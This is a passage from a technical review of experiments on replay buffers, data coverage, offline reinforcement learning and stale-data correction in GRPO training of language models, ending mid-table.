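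The proposition also doesn't account for the model or the sampling noise. It concerns minimising one factor in an upper bound on the loss, and a low value of that factor doesn't ensure a good fit. For example, the A/B model diverges on uniform data.

### Entropy, coverage and closeness to an optimal policy

For a broader test, Santos and colleagues trained offline DQN and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) on fixed datasets from six environments. Two are 8 × 8 grids, one with interior walls, and each has five actions and so 320 state-action pairs. Another has five parallel paths, each five states long, where a wrong action ends the attempt. The other three are the pendulum, mountain car and CartPole control tasks. They trained each configuration four times and ran five test episodes per evaluation.

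The data came from policies based on the optimal Q-values. Some policies chose a random action a fraction ε of the time and the best action otherwise. Others favored high-valued actions to an adjustable degree, which was negative for some datasets, so those policies favored low-valued actions. A second version of each dataset included every state-action pair at least once.

Datasets with high entropy tended to give higher returns for both algorithms, although some with lower entropy did just as well. Coverage mattered most for DQN, which performed unreliably on data from optimal or nearly optimal policies, improved as ε increased, and in some environments got worse again when the data became almost random. Adding the missing state-action pairs helped DQN substantially. Without them, no data corrected its values for the missing actions, as in the A/B example with data only from "back". CQL's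 pessimism about such actions let it learn well from nearly optimal data, and it gained little from the added pairs.

In the first grid, the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so no true value exceeds 10. Yet for the worst type of dataset, DQN's average Q-value error reached 245,000. The 0.9 per cent divergence rate that Fu and colleagues found therefore can't be used to predict what happens when training on a fixed dataset with missing state-action pairs, where the program can't collect data to correct its mistakes.

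Full coverage wasn't necessary for good results. These datasets, without added pairs, all gave DQN a high return:

| Environment | Data | Pairs covered | Return, as a fraction of the best | Average Q-value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | Uniform | 100% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| First grid | ε = 0.6 | 87% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Mountain car | Uniform | 100% | 0.94 | 1.98 |
| Mountain car | ε = 0.3 | 68% | 0.97 | 2.45 |

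In mountain car, learning from the dataset with less coverage gave a larger average value error but a slightly higher return. That error is averaged over all state-action pairs, including many that a good policy never visits.

Even when every state-action pair appeared in the data, returns fell as the distance between the data distribution and the nearest optimal policy's distribution grew. Santos and colleagues suggest that a greater distance slows the spread of correct values between states. Their settings make this plausible. A grid dataset has 50,000 transitions, and the program draws 100 per update and refreshes its target network every 1,000 updates. That makes 100,000 draws between refreshes, so a pair that appears once in the dataset is drawn only about twice. If the route to the goal consists of such pairs, the goal's value has to pass back through 14 moves with very little training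 at each.

They take this as evidence that a bounded concentrability coefficient may not be enough. But the bounds get worse as the coefficient grows, and including one copy of each state-action pair only makes the coefficient finite. At γ = 0.9, an optimal policy's first action has an occupancy of at least 0.1. If it occurs once in 50,000 transitions, its density ratio is at least 5,000, and poor results at such a ratio are consistent with the theory.

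With full coverage, DQN did better than CQL, especially on data far from an optimal policy's. CQL's penalty on rare actions also suppressed useful ones. The three helpful properties are hard to separate completely, because changing ε alters entropy, coverage and closeness together. They also conflict at the extremes, since a policy that follows a single best route has low entropy and leaves most state-action pairs uncovered.

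### A chain of 15 states

A newer experiment keeps the data fixed and restricts how the network can change. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of 15 states with two actions, left and right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Moving right from the second-last state earns an expected reward of 0.9, and γ is 0.97. The data are 500 transitions collected by a policy that picks actions at random, and the target policy always moves right.

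The critic has two hidden layers of 256 units and receives 64 fixed random features. In the ordinary version, training can change all 82,176 weights, although the environment has only 30 state-action pairs. The low-rank version freezes the two large weight matrices at their random starting values and learns a correction BA to each, where B has r columns and A has r rows. At r = 1, this leaves 1,088 trainable weights, including the output layer, in a network of the same size.

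Zhuang and colleagues tried nine ranks from 1 to 256, with 12,000 training steps and five random seeds. When they trained the critic directly on the true values, using uniformly drawn pairs, the ordinary version had the lowest error. When they used bootstrapped targets and the random policy's buffer, small ranks had a lower error under the target policy's state distribution than the ordinary version, and rank 1 was best. Small ranks also settled at a lower Bellman error, calculated over all pairs with the true dynamics.

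The restriction therefore hurt when the targets were correct and helped when the network had to learn from its own estimates. But the two conditions differ in more than bootstrapping. The first draws pairs uniformly and uses exact values, while the second has a finite buffer, random next states and data from the wrong policy. A third condition with bootstrapped targets and data from the target policy would show whether the mismatch is responsible. The experiment is compatible with the advantage of large networks in the eight-environment study, because the low-rank critic keeps its full width.

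### From small environments to large networks

In most of these experiments, the network could have stored a separate value for every state-action pair. The 256-state graph has 512 pairs, while the largest networks in that study have 65,536 weights between their hidden layers alone. When a network fits every target exactly, it behaves like a table, and the weighting affects only how fast it learns. The compromises in the shared-parameter examples arise more often when a network has to generalise across far more states than it can fit separately.

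Small environments also make it easy to add one example of every state-action pair, which is impossible when the states are camera images. In the six-environment study, transitions were nearly deterministic and the networks could represent the optimal values. Santos and colleagues expect that noisier environments would require more samples per pair, and that a less capable network would do better if training concentrated on the pairs relevant to good behaviour. That would favour data closer to an optimal policy's occupancy over uniform data.

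Some findings carried over to larger tasks. When Fu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on simulated locomotion, larger networks again learned better and divergence was again rare. The ranking of sampling methods carried over less well. In the small environments, prioritized experience replay was among the best methods that used a buffer, but it worked poorly on the locomotion tasks. Adversarial feature matching clearly improved TD3 on those tasks and helped soft actor-critic only slightly.

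The best rank for a low-rank critic also depends on the scale of the problem. Rank 1 worked best on the chain, but Zhuang and colleagues used rank 96 for their main locomotion tests with the same base algorithm. With a critic 512 units wide, low-rank training had an average return of 701.3 over seven tasks, against 701.1 for ordinary training. With a deeper critic 1,024 units wide, the averages were 777.2 and 719.7. In a separate test on a walking robot, the low-rank critic had the highest return but not the lowest Bellman error on held-out transitions. Nobody can calculate the true Q-values for a task of that size, so we can't tell which critic was more accurate in the states the policy visited.

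## Experiments with deep networks on growing and fixed buffers

Researchers can't calculate the current policy's occupancy in tasks with camera images or dozens of moving joints, so they change how a program fills or samples its buffer and compare the resulting returns. Some experiments use a buffer that grows as the program acts, and others use a fixed buffer that another program filled.

### Recency, replay volume and entropy

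Most current methods sample a growing buffer uniformly, although newer transitions usually come from policies closer to the current one. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested when favouring newer transitions works better. They describe a sampling scheme by three numbers:

- Expected recency is the average position of the drawn transitions in the buffer, on a scale from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest. Uniform sampling has an expected recency of 0.5.
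- Replay volume is the number of stored transitions that the program draws per step in the environment, which equals its updates per step times its batch size. DQN draws 32 transitions every four steps, so its replay volume is 8.
- Sampling entropy, −Σ p ln p over the chances p of drawing each transition, measures how widely the draws spread. For uniform sampling from n transitions it is ln n.

Truncated geometric replay draws transition i from a buffer of capacity N with probability proportional to 2^{αi/(N−1)}. At α = 10 and N = 1 million, the probability doubles every 100,000 positions. The newest transition is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, and the expected recency is 0.86. No distribution with that expected recency has higher entropy.

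They compared the truncated geometric sampler with uniform sampling on 13 tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid has to walk, crawl, climb stairs or sit down. Both samplers were used with SimbaV2, a recent actor-critic method, for a million steps per run and five random seeds per setting. The score was the normalised return averaged over the whole run, which reflects learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy. At two updates per step and 256 transitions per batch, the two samplers scored about the same. As the update rate fell towards one every 16 steps, or the batch size towards 16, the truncated geometric sampler began to outscore uniform sampling.

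In a million-step run with a million-transition buffer, the replay volume equals the average number of times each transition is drawn. That number is 512 at SimbaV2's standard setting and 16 at the lowest update rate, so favouring recent data helped only when the program reused each transition relatively few times. Results on other tasks fit this pattern. Favouring recent data improved performance by 1.2 per cent over 30 tasks at the standard setting, and by 18.9 per cent over 56 Atari games for DQN, which had a replay volume of 8.

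Wrong proportions of old and new data don't explain this pattern on their own. Changing the replay volume doesn't change each sampler's proportions, so harm caused only by the proportions should persist at high volume. But with many updates, the network can fit old and new targets closely and behave more like a table, for which the weighting mainly affects speed. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for evaluating a policy from a buffer. In its bound, uniform sampling has the best statistical limit, but a distribution concentrated on data relevant to the current policy can approach its own limit in fewer updates.

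One of Korniak and colleagues' results fits their explanation poorly. FastTD3, a method that simulates 128 humanoids in parallel, makes one update per 64 steps, and favouring recent data improved its score by 14.1 per cent over 29 tasks. They class FastTD3's replay volume as low, but each of its batches holds 32,768 transitions, so by their formula the replay volume is 32,768/64 = 512, the same as in SimbaV2's standard setting, where the gain was 1.2 per cent. The number of updates may matter separately from the number of draws, since a batch of any size changes the network only once. In a test that held SimbaV2's replay volume at 64, the gain was 8.6 per cent with two small batches per step and 15.9 per cent with one large batch every four steps, although it didn't rise steadily in between.

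### The same recency, different results

Korniak and colleagues then compared three samplers with the same expected recency on 20 HumanoidBench tasks, using BRC, a method that trains one large network on all the tasks. The samplers were truncated geometric replay, uniform sampling from a shorter buffer, and Emphasizing Recent Experience (ERE), the older method that Fan and Ramadge found to be close to 1/age weighting. The table gives each sampler's entropy, the size of a uniform buffer with the same entropy, and the change in score relative to uniform sampling from a million transitions.

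| Sampler | Expected recency | Entropy | Equivalent uniform buffer | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated geometric | 0.85 | 12.9 | about 390,000 | +12.9% |
| Shorter buffer | 0.85 | 12.6 | about 290,000 | +4.6% |
| ERE | 0.85 | 12.2 | about 200,000 | −41.4% |

They conclude that a sampler should favour recent data smoothly and keep its entropy high. The first two rows support this, but these samplers also differ in coverage. The shorter buffer discards everything older than about 290,000 steps, while the truncated geometric sampler still draws some of that older data. The extra gain could come from those old state-action pairs rather than from entropy itself.

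The ERE result is harder to interpret. ERE works in cycles of K updates. Update k draws uniformly from the most recent N × η^{1000k/K} transitions, subject to a minimum, so the window shrinks during each cycle. Korniak and colleagues say that they lowered η to match the recency of the other samplers, which made many updates draw from the smallest window. But by their formula, η = 0.996 already gives an expected recency of about 0.88 on a full buffer, so lowering the recency to 0.85 would require a higher η and larger windows. In a separate test on the same 20 tasks, ERE with η = 0.996 was only slightly behind truncated geometric replay. The loss of 41.4 per cent therefore comes from one unusual configuration, whose cause is unclear, and is weak evidence about ERE in normal use.

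Another test applied the recent-data sampler to only the critic or only the actor. The critic accounted for 6.6 percentage points of the 12.9 per cent gain and the actor for 6.3. Better-fitted values are therefore only part of the benefit, and the choice of states in which the program improves its policy seems to matter about as much.

### Recency as a proxy for occupancy

None of these experiments measured how close the sampled data were to the current policy's occupancy. Recency is only a proxy for this, because it ignores how much the policy has changed. Suppose a buffer in the A/B environment holds a million transitions, first from "stay" and then from "back", which is the current policy. In the long run, "stay" spends no time in A and "back" spends half its time there. The share of A in the training data depends on when the policy changed:

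| Last change of policy | Uniform sampling | Truncated geometric, α = 10 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 steps ago | 25% | 48% | 50% |
| 10,000 steps ago | 0.5% | 3.4% | 50% |

The truncated geometric sampler has an expected recency of 0.86 in both rows, but its data nearly match the current policy in the first row and are far from it in the second. If the policy hadn't changed, uniform sampling would match it equally well and use the data more evenly. The classifier-based weights of Sinha and colleagues adapt to such differences but require training another network.

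Prioritized experience replay draws transitions with large value errors more often, regardless of their age or their occupancy under the current policy. It can therefore favor state-action pairs that the current policy never visits. In Korniak and colleagues' tests, prioritized replay scored about the same as uniform sampling with FastTD3 and modestly better with BRC, where maintaining the priorities added substantial computing time. Its advantage over uniform sampling tended to grow as replay volume fell. It had helped much more in Fu and colleagues' small environments.

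### Keeping old states with less storage

The comparison with the shorter buffer suggests that old transitions are worth keeping, though perhaps not all of them. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the benefits of a large buffer with 10 to 50 times less storage. Simply keeping every tenth old transition, or a random sample, causes a problem because the training target for a transition from s to s′ uses the value at s′, and the transition that started at s′ has probably been discarded. In terms of the flow equation, the stored data then contain arrivals at s′ but no departures. No update corrects the value at s′ directly, and it shifts whenever the network learns about other states.

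Panahi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Pinball, a task of steering a ball around obstacles. They collected 1,000 transitions from a fixed policy, trained several networks on all of them for 1,000 updates, and then continued training on only about 100 transitions. The value estimates diverged when these transitions were isolated, but became accurate when a network was trained on a chain of ten-step transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. The updates bootstrapped from the same state-action pairs in both cases, but the values of those pairs were themselves trained only in the chain.

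The full method keeps the most recent 10,000 transitions unchanged and compresses older ones into a chain of 90,000 links of ten steps each, so 100,000 stored items cover about 910,000 steps. Each batch takes 28 transitions from the recent buffer and four from the chain, so the newest 1 per cent of the history supplies 87.5 per cent of the draws.

A ten-step link records rewards that an older and probably worse policy earned, which biases its targets downwards. To offset this, the method fits an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high outcomes. At τ = 0.9, for example, errors from estimating too low count nine times as much as errors from estimating too high, so the expectile of two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 10, is 9. This is useful when outcomes differ because some actions were better than others, but when they differ by chance, the program will overvalue gambles.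 Panahi and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal policy only for deterministic environments.

The experiments covered 12 Atari games, with ten runs per game. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, a tenth of the usual million, the method scored higher overall than the full buffer. It did better in six games, tied in one and did slightly worse in five. With 20,000 transitions, it scored lower overall than the full buffer but did at least as well in five games. It also beat an ordinary buffer of the same size in 82 of 120 paired runs at 100,000 transitions and 80 of 120 at 20,000.

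These results suggest that a program can tolerate state frequencies far from those of any one policy, but that it also needs some training on the states used in its targets. Weights based only on action probabilities can't provide that training, because they don't show which states the buffer lacks. In the tests that removed one component at a time, keeping the chain of states mattered more than bootstrapping from the stored next action.

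### Leaving out the state part of the ratio

Some programs start with a policy trained on a fixed dataset and then improve it by acting. They have to decide how much of the old data to use beside the new. Song, Lee and Park (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, define a transition's "on-policyness" as

d^π(s) × π(a|s)

and then drop d^π(s), treating it as the same for every state. They give two reasons. Estimating it is impractical in continuous environments, and it might make the program concentrate on states that it has already explored thoroughly.

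Even the full expression for on-policyness isn't the density ratio, because it doesn't divide by the pair's frequency in the buffer. Weighting every stored transition by it would count common pairs twice, once through their number and again through their weight. In the buffer that is half "stay" and half "back", the correct share of (A,go) for the target policy "back" is 0.526. Weighting by full on-policyness gives 0.594, and weighting by the action probability alone gives 0.569, which is closer to the correct share.

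The Adaptive Replay Buffer, however, gives all transitions in a run the same weight, which is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the run, raised to the power 1/λ. If one of two runs has action probabilities twice as high at every step, its weight is twice as high at λ = 1 and four times as high at λ = 0.5. Over 100 steps, the products of the two runs' action probabilities would differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10³⁰, so taking the geometric mean avoids the extreme variance of ordinary importance sampling.

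Weighting whole runs also restores part of the missing state factor, because a run whose actions all suit the current policy probably passed through states that policy visits. In the A/B buffer, low values of λ leave almost only "back" runs, and the share of (A,go) becomes the correct 0.526. Song and colleagues found that whole-run weights led to a much higher final score than separate weights in the one maze task where they compared the two. They attribute the improvement to lower variance, but the recovered state information may also have helped.

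They added the buffer to three existing methods and trained each for a million updates on the old data, then for a million steps in the environment. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the three methods. "Learned weights" is an earlier method that trains a network to estimate how closely a stored transition resembles new data.

| Old data | Uniform | Half old, half new | Learned weights | Adaptive |
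|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random policy | 18.8 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Locomotion, replay buffer of a medium policy | 75.4 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 86.6 |
| Locomotion, medium policy | 70.3 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and expert policies | 97.5 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| Ant maze | 78.6 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 88.2 |

The adaptive buffer helped most when the old data were poor, because it moved quickly to new experience. A simple, stable correction for actions can evidently be more useful than a learned estimate of resemblance. None of the experiments added an accurate state factor to the same method, so they don't show that the state factor is unimportant.

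Concentrating the draws too strongly also hurt performance here. The method caps the log-probabilities it uses, and in a large ant maze the default cap of 7 gave a score of 82. Raising the cap to 9 lowered the score to 70, and raising it to 12 lowered it to 29.5, with very large differences between runs. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to a small part of the data supplying too many of the draws.

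### Learning from another program's buffer

All the programs above keep collecting experience. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, removed this possibility. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and trained a second DDPG program on data from the first in three ways:

- The second program learned from all one million transitions of a completed training run, in which the first had added strong random noise to its actions.
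- Both programs learned at the same time from the same buffer, but only the first one acted.
- The second program learned from a million transitions of a fully trained expert.

In all three cases the second program performed much worse than the one that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With expert data, it soon chose actions that the expert never took, because the network overestimated their values. The same happened in the A/B environment with data only from "back".

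Fujimoto and colleagues distinguish three sources of this error. The buffer may lack a state-action pair, it may contain too few samples to represent random transitions correctly, or the loss may put too little weight on the pairs that the current policy visits. Reweighting addresses only the last source. Their solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the buffer. The follow-up *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) used Atari data collected by a single policy. The existing methods again performed worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

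### When a large buffer is enough

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion with much more data. They trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every transition, about 50 million per run, so each dataset included experience from every policy between the first random one and the last. They then trained new agents on these datasets without collecting more data, using five times as many updates as the original DQN. A score of 100 per cent is the score of the fully trained original.

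| Offline method | Median score | Games better than the original DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

QR-DQN predicts a distribution of returns instead of only their average. "An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning" introduces REM, which trains random mixtures of many value estimates. Neither method corrects for the difference between the stored data and the current policy.

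The amount of data was important. In tests on five games, QR-DQN and REM still performed about as well as the original DQN on most of them when trained on a random tenth of the runs, but failed badly with a hundredth. A hundredth is about 500,000 transitions, half the size of DQN's usual buffer. It still includes runs from all stages of training, so a variety of policies isn't enough if each supplies too little data. Programs that learned from only the first tenth of training usually did better than the best policy from that period, so good data weren't essential.

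Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the first of Fujimoto and colleagues' designs. DDPG had failed on this kind of data. TD3, a later method that reduces overestimation, clearly outperformed the program that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ. The choice of algorithm therefore explains part of the disagreement between the two papers.

Agarwal and colleagues' offline programs got some help from the environment. The programs' performance began to fall after enough updates, and the researchers used test games to decide when to stop training. The programs didn't learn from these games, but a truly offline program couldn't use them to choose its final policy.

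### An active and a passive learner

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) builds on the second of Fujimoto and colleagues' designs in a much larger study. It pairs an active learner, which plays the game, with a passive one that plays only in tests. Both use Double DQN, a variant of DQN, and train on the same batches in the same order. Only their random starting weights differ. Across 57 Atari games, the passive learner usually did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the buffer's states on average, although they assigned similar values to the active learner's usual actions.

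More training on the same data made the passive learner worse. A larger buffer helped somewhat but mostly delayed its decline. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who also found that the original version of DQN did worse offline in most games. They got a better result for offline DQN with Adam, but they compared it with an online learner that used the older optimiser. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave Adam to both learners, both improved and the gap between them remained. The 50 million transitions, the newer algorithms and the choice of stopping point are still plausible reasons for Agarwal and colleagues' success.

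Ostrovski and colleagues also copied the active learner, including its weights, partway through training. The active copy then stopped learning and only collected data, while the passive copy kept training on that data. At the moment of copying, the data came from the passive copy's own policy, which already played well. The passive copy's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed more slowly when the passive copy trained on a frozen buffer of data from many recent policies.

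### Wrong weights, missing actions and lack of feedback

A passive learner can fail because the buffer has the wrong proportions, because it lacks some actions, or because the learner never sees the results of its own choices. Ostrovski and colleagues' tests help to separate these explanations:

| Change | Result for the passive learner |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped targets from the active learner | Small improvement |
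| Data from a copy of its own starting policy | Collapse |
| More random actions by the active learner | Substantial improvement relative to the active learner |
| The active learner's values for every action | Much smaller gap, none in some games |
| 10 to 20 per cent of its own data | Much smaller gap |
| 50 per cent of its own data | No gap |

Wrong weighting of the data can't have started the copied learner's collapse, since its data matched its policy at the outset. Bootstrapping wasn't necessary for the collapse either, because the policy also collapsed when the network learned from complete returns, even though its average error on the stored actions became small. This agrees with Young and Sutton's examples, in which accurate values for one policy's actions still led to a bad choice of the next policy.

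Missing actions explain the failure better. A policy that acts randomly 1 per cent of the time in a game with four actions takes each non-preferred action on only 0.25 per cent of its visits to a state. So few samples hardly constrain the network's value for that action. If the network then overestimates the action and the policy switches to it, the correct action weight jumps to 400, which amplifies the noise in those few samples.

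The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from the test in which the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action. It trained on the same states as before and still collected no data of its own, so the only addition was information about the actions that the active learner hadn't taken. This removed most of the gap. The gap that remained in some games must have another cause, such as the passive learner reaching states that the buffer lacks.

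An active learner tries the actions it overestimates and stores the results, and this corrective feedback selectively supplies the missing information, which a passive learner never gets. The tests with the learner's own data don't completely separate the effect of feedback from that of variety, because the mixture also contains a second policy's experience. A comparison with data from an unrelated third learner would separate them. But Ostrovski and colleagues did try an unlimited supply of data from many versions of the active learner, which was not clearly better than the frozen buffer. Extra variety was therefore less useful than data about the passive learner's own mistakes.

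The network affects how much the missing data harm learning. On small control tasks, wider networks had smaller gaps between the active and passive learners, and deeper ones had larger gaps. On Atari, the gap shrank as the passive learner shared more of the active learner's layers, and it disappeared when only the last layer trained separately. Similarly, the low-rank critic of Zhuang and colleagues did better with bootstrapped targets when less of the network could change.

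### Later versions of the experiment

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. One might expect this approach to depend less on who collected the data, because the environment's rules are the same for every policy. They trained an active learner, a passive learner that received the same batches in the same order, and a third learner that could sample the active learner's complete buffer from the start. They used 31 tasks, with three random seeds per task.

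Both offline learners generally did worse than the active one, although access to the complete buffer sometimes sped up early progress. In a simple maze, all three learned from the same experience, but only the active learner reached the goal. The buffer covered its policy far better than the others'. The locations along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the learner with the complete buffer and 37 for the one with ordered batches.

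The model's errors were only part of the problem. When Chen, Shi and colleagues gave the offline learners a copy of the active learner's model throughout training, they still did worse than the active learner, to varying degrees. A policy without its own trials can learn to exploit the model's errors, which lead it into unfamiliar states where the model is even less accurate.

Data from exploration reduced the gap, but expert demonstrations alone weren't enough for good performance. A program that collected new data when the model's prediction error was high matched the active learner's performance using new interactions equal to about 6 per cent of the original dataset. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ostrovski and colleagues' 10 to 20 per cent, which is the learner's own share of each training batch. Both results show, however, that a modest amount of well-chosen feedback can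 make up for much of what a fixed buffer lacks.

The difficulty also occurs when the learner and the policy that collected the data start from the same weights. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, restarted a language model from its original weights and repeated the reinforcement learning on outputs stored from the first run, in their original order. Performance collapsed, and importance weights delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

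## Stale data in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually works in rounds. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker scores them (for example, by comparing an answer with the known solution to a maths problem), and a training update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Writing the responses can take over 80 per cent of the computation, according to *RL Experience Replay* (2026). Reusing responses from earlier versions of the model, which researchers call stale data, can reduce this computation.

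Some mismatch is hard to avoid. Many systems generate responses and train the model in parallel, so the model changes while responses are still being generated. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, point out that even fresh responses can be slightly off-policy, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities.

### Text as a decision process

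The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The transition is known, since the program appends the token to the text. Rewards usually come only at the end of the response, without discounting. The occupancy of a prefix, meaning the prompt and the first few tokens of a response, is therefore the probability that the policy writes those tokens.

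Only one history leads to each prefix, so the state factor of the density ratio needs no averaging over histories. Let ρ_i be the probability of token i under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Then

d^π(s_t) / d^D(s_t) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_{t−1}

and multiplying by ρ_t gives the full ratio for the prefix and its next token. A program can calculate this from stored probabilities, with no need for the estimation methods that other environments require.

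The difficulty is that the product of many token ratios can be very large or very small. Over 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01 and about 1/23,000 if every ratio is 0.99. Real ratios vary, and over text from the old policy they average exactly 1, so a few responses have very large products and most have small ones. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, found that token ratios stayed fairly stable across positions during training, while prefix ratios moved further from 1 towards the end of long responses.

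Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each token has an advantage of 1.73 in the correct responses and −0.58 in the wrong ones.

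GRPO does not fit a value function, so it has no bootstrapped targets. The evidence from language models therefore concerns biased policy updates more than errors in fitted values. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes critics trained on off-policy data as "unexplored for LLMs", though such critics are standard elsewhere.

### Token-level and sequence-level correction

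GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by its token ratio ρ_t and clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. As in PPO, this corrects for changes in how the policy chooses tokens after a given prefix, but not for changes in how often it reaches that prefix. Suppose the old policy began 20 per cent of its answers with a guess and the current policy begins only 1 per cent that way. If the two policies continue identically after a guess, all the later token ratios are 1, so those continuations get 20 times the weight they should have.

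Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, bound the resulting error in the gradient at position t by

G × √(2 Σ_{j<t} K_j)

where G limits the size of the gradient at any prefix and K_j is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' choices differ at token j. If token ratios typically differ from 1 by 10 per cent, K_j is about 0.005. After 400 tokens the bound reaches 2G, the most the error could be even if the two policies had no prefixes in common.

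A sequence-level weight is the product of all the token ratios in the response. It corrects for the distribution of prefixes and for the reward's dependence on how the old policy finished the response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that sequence-level weights give an unbiased gradient of the true objective, while token-level weights give an unbiased gradient of a substitute objective.

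Multiplying token ratios to correct for stale data can produce weights with very high variance. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the ratios are independent and each has variance δ, their product over t tokens has variance (1+δ)^t − 1. If the ratios typically deviate from 1 by 10 per cent, δ is 0.01, and the variance of the product is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. By effective sample size, about 21,000 stored responses of 1,000 tokens are then equivalent to one fresh response.

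Zhang and colleagues therefore weight token t by the product of the ratios only up to t. Leaving out the later ratios, which average 1, reduces variance, and they prove that the gradient stays unbiased. But the proof requires an advantage that depends only on the prefix and the next token. Their practical method uses the final reward, as GRPO does, and that reward also depends on the rest of the response, which the old policy generated. The prefix product corrects for how often each prefix occurs, but the advantage still reflects how well the old policy continued after the token.

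Other methods shrink the product by taking a root. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of all the ratios in a response, and Cai and colleagues use the geometric mean up to token t. The table gives the weight on token 500 of a 1,000-token response if every token ratio is 1.01:

| Weight | Value | Prefixes corrected | Rest of the response corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 1.01 | No | No |
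| Product up to the token | 145 | Yes | No |
| Product over the whole response | 21,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 1.01 | No | No |

Cai and colleagues present their method as a correction of the state distribution, and it improved average maths scores by up to 48 per cent over GRPO. However, the method gives a prefix that has become about 143 times as likely almost the same weight as one whose probability hasn't changed. The improvement is therefore better evidence for limiting updates according to the whole prefix than for matching the current policy's occupancy.

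### Updates after an unlikely prefix

GRPO programs commonly make about four updates before they generate new responses. To test how stale updates harm training, Tian and colleagues raised this interval to 1,024 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. With the usual clipping range, accuracy levelled off at a lower value. With a clipping range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

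Before the collapse, the current policy had made many tokens from below-average responses extremely unlikely. Tian and colleagues call such a token a trigger if its ratio falls below a very small threshold, such as 1/10,000. They then removed different tokens from the training loss:

- Removing only the triggers did not prevent the collapse.
- Removing the other tokens after the first trigger did, even though the triggers themselves stayed in the loss.
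- Removing everything after the first trigger, or the whole response, also worked.

A trigger's ratio is tiny, so the trigger has little effect on the update. The tokens after it may have ordinary ratios, and token-level correction gives them full weight even though the current policy would almost never write the text before them. The comparison of masks is unusually direct evidence that the missing prefix factor matters, but none of the masks removed only tokens from before the trigger, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of the removed tokens' position from the effect of their number.

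The final method keeps the wide clipping range and drops any below-average response that contains a trigger. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training runs of 4,096 updates:

| Model | GRPO, interval 4 | GRPO, interval 1,024 | New method, interval 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
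| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Training took about a third less time on average than with an interval of 4. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same five benchmarks, which raises every method's score and can hide a decline late in training. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 45.7 when the original model generated all the data before training began, so occasional new responses helped but weren't essential.

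### How old the data may be

Counting updates is an incomplete measure of staleness, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further with each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both quantities while training Llama models with one and three billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. They used ordinary GRPO with no extra correction for stale data. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before collapse:

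| Learning rate | Interval 8 | Interval 16 | Interval 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
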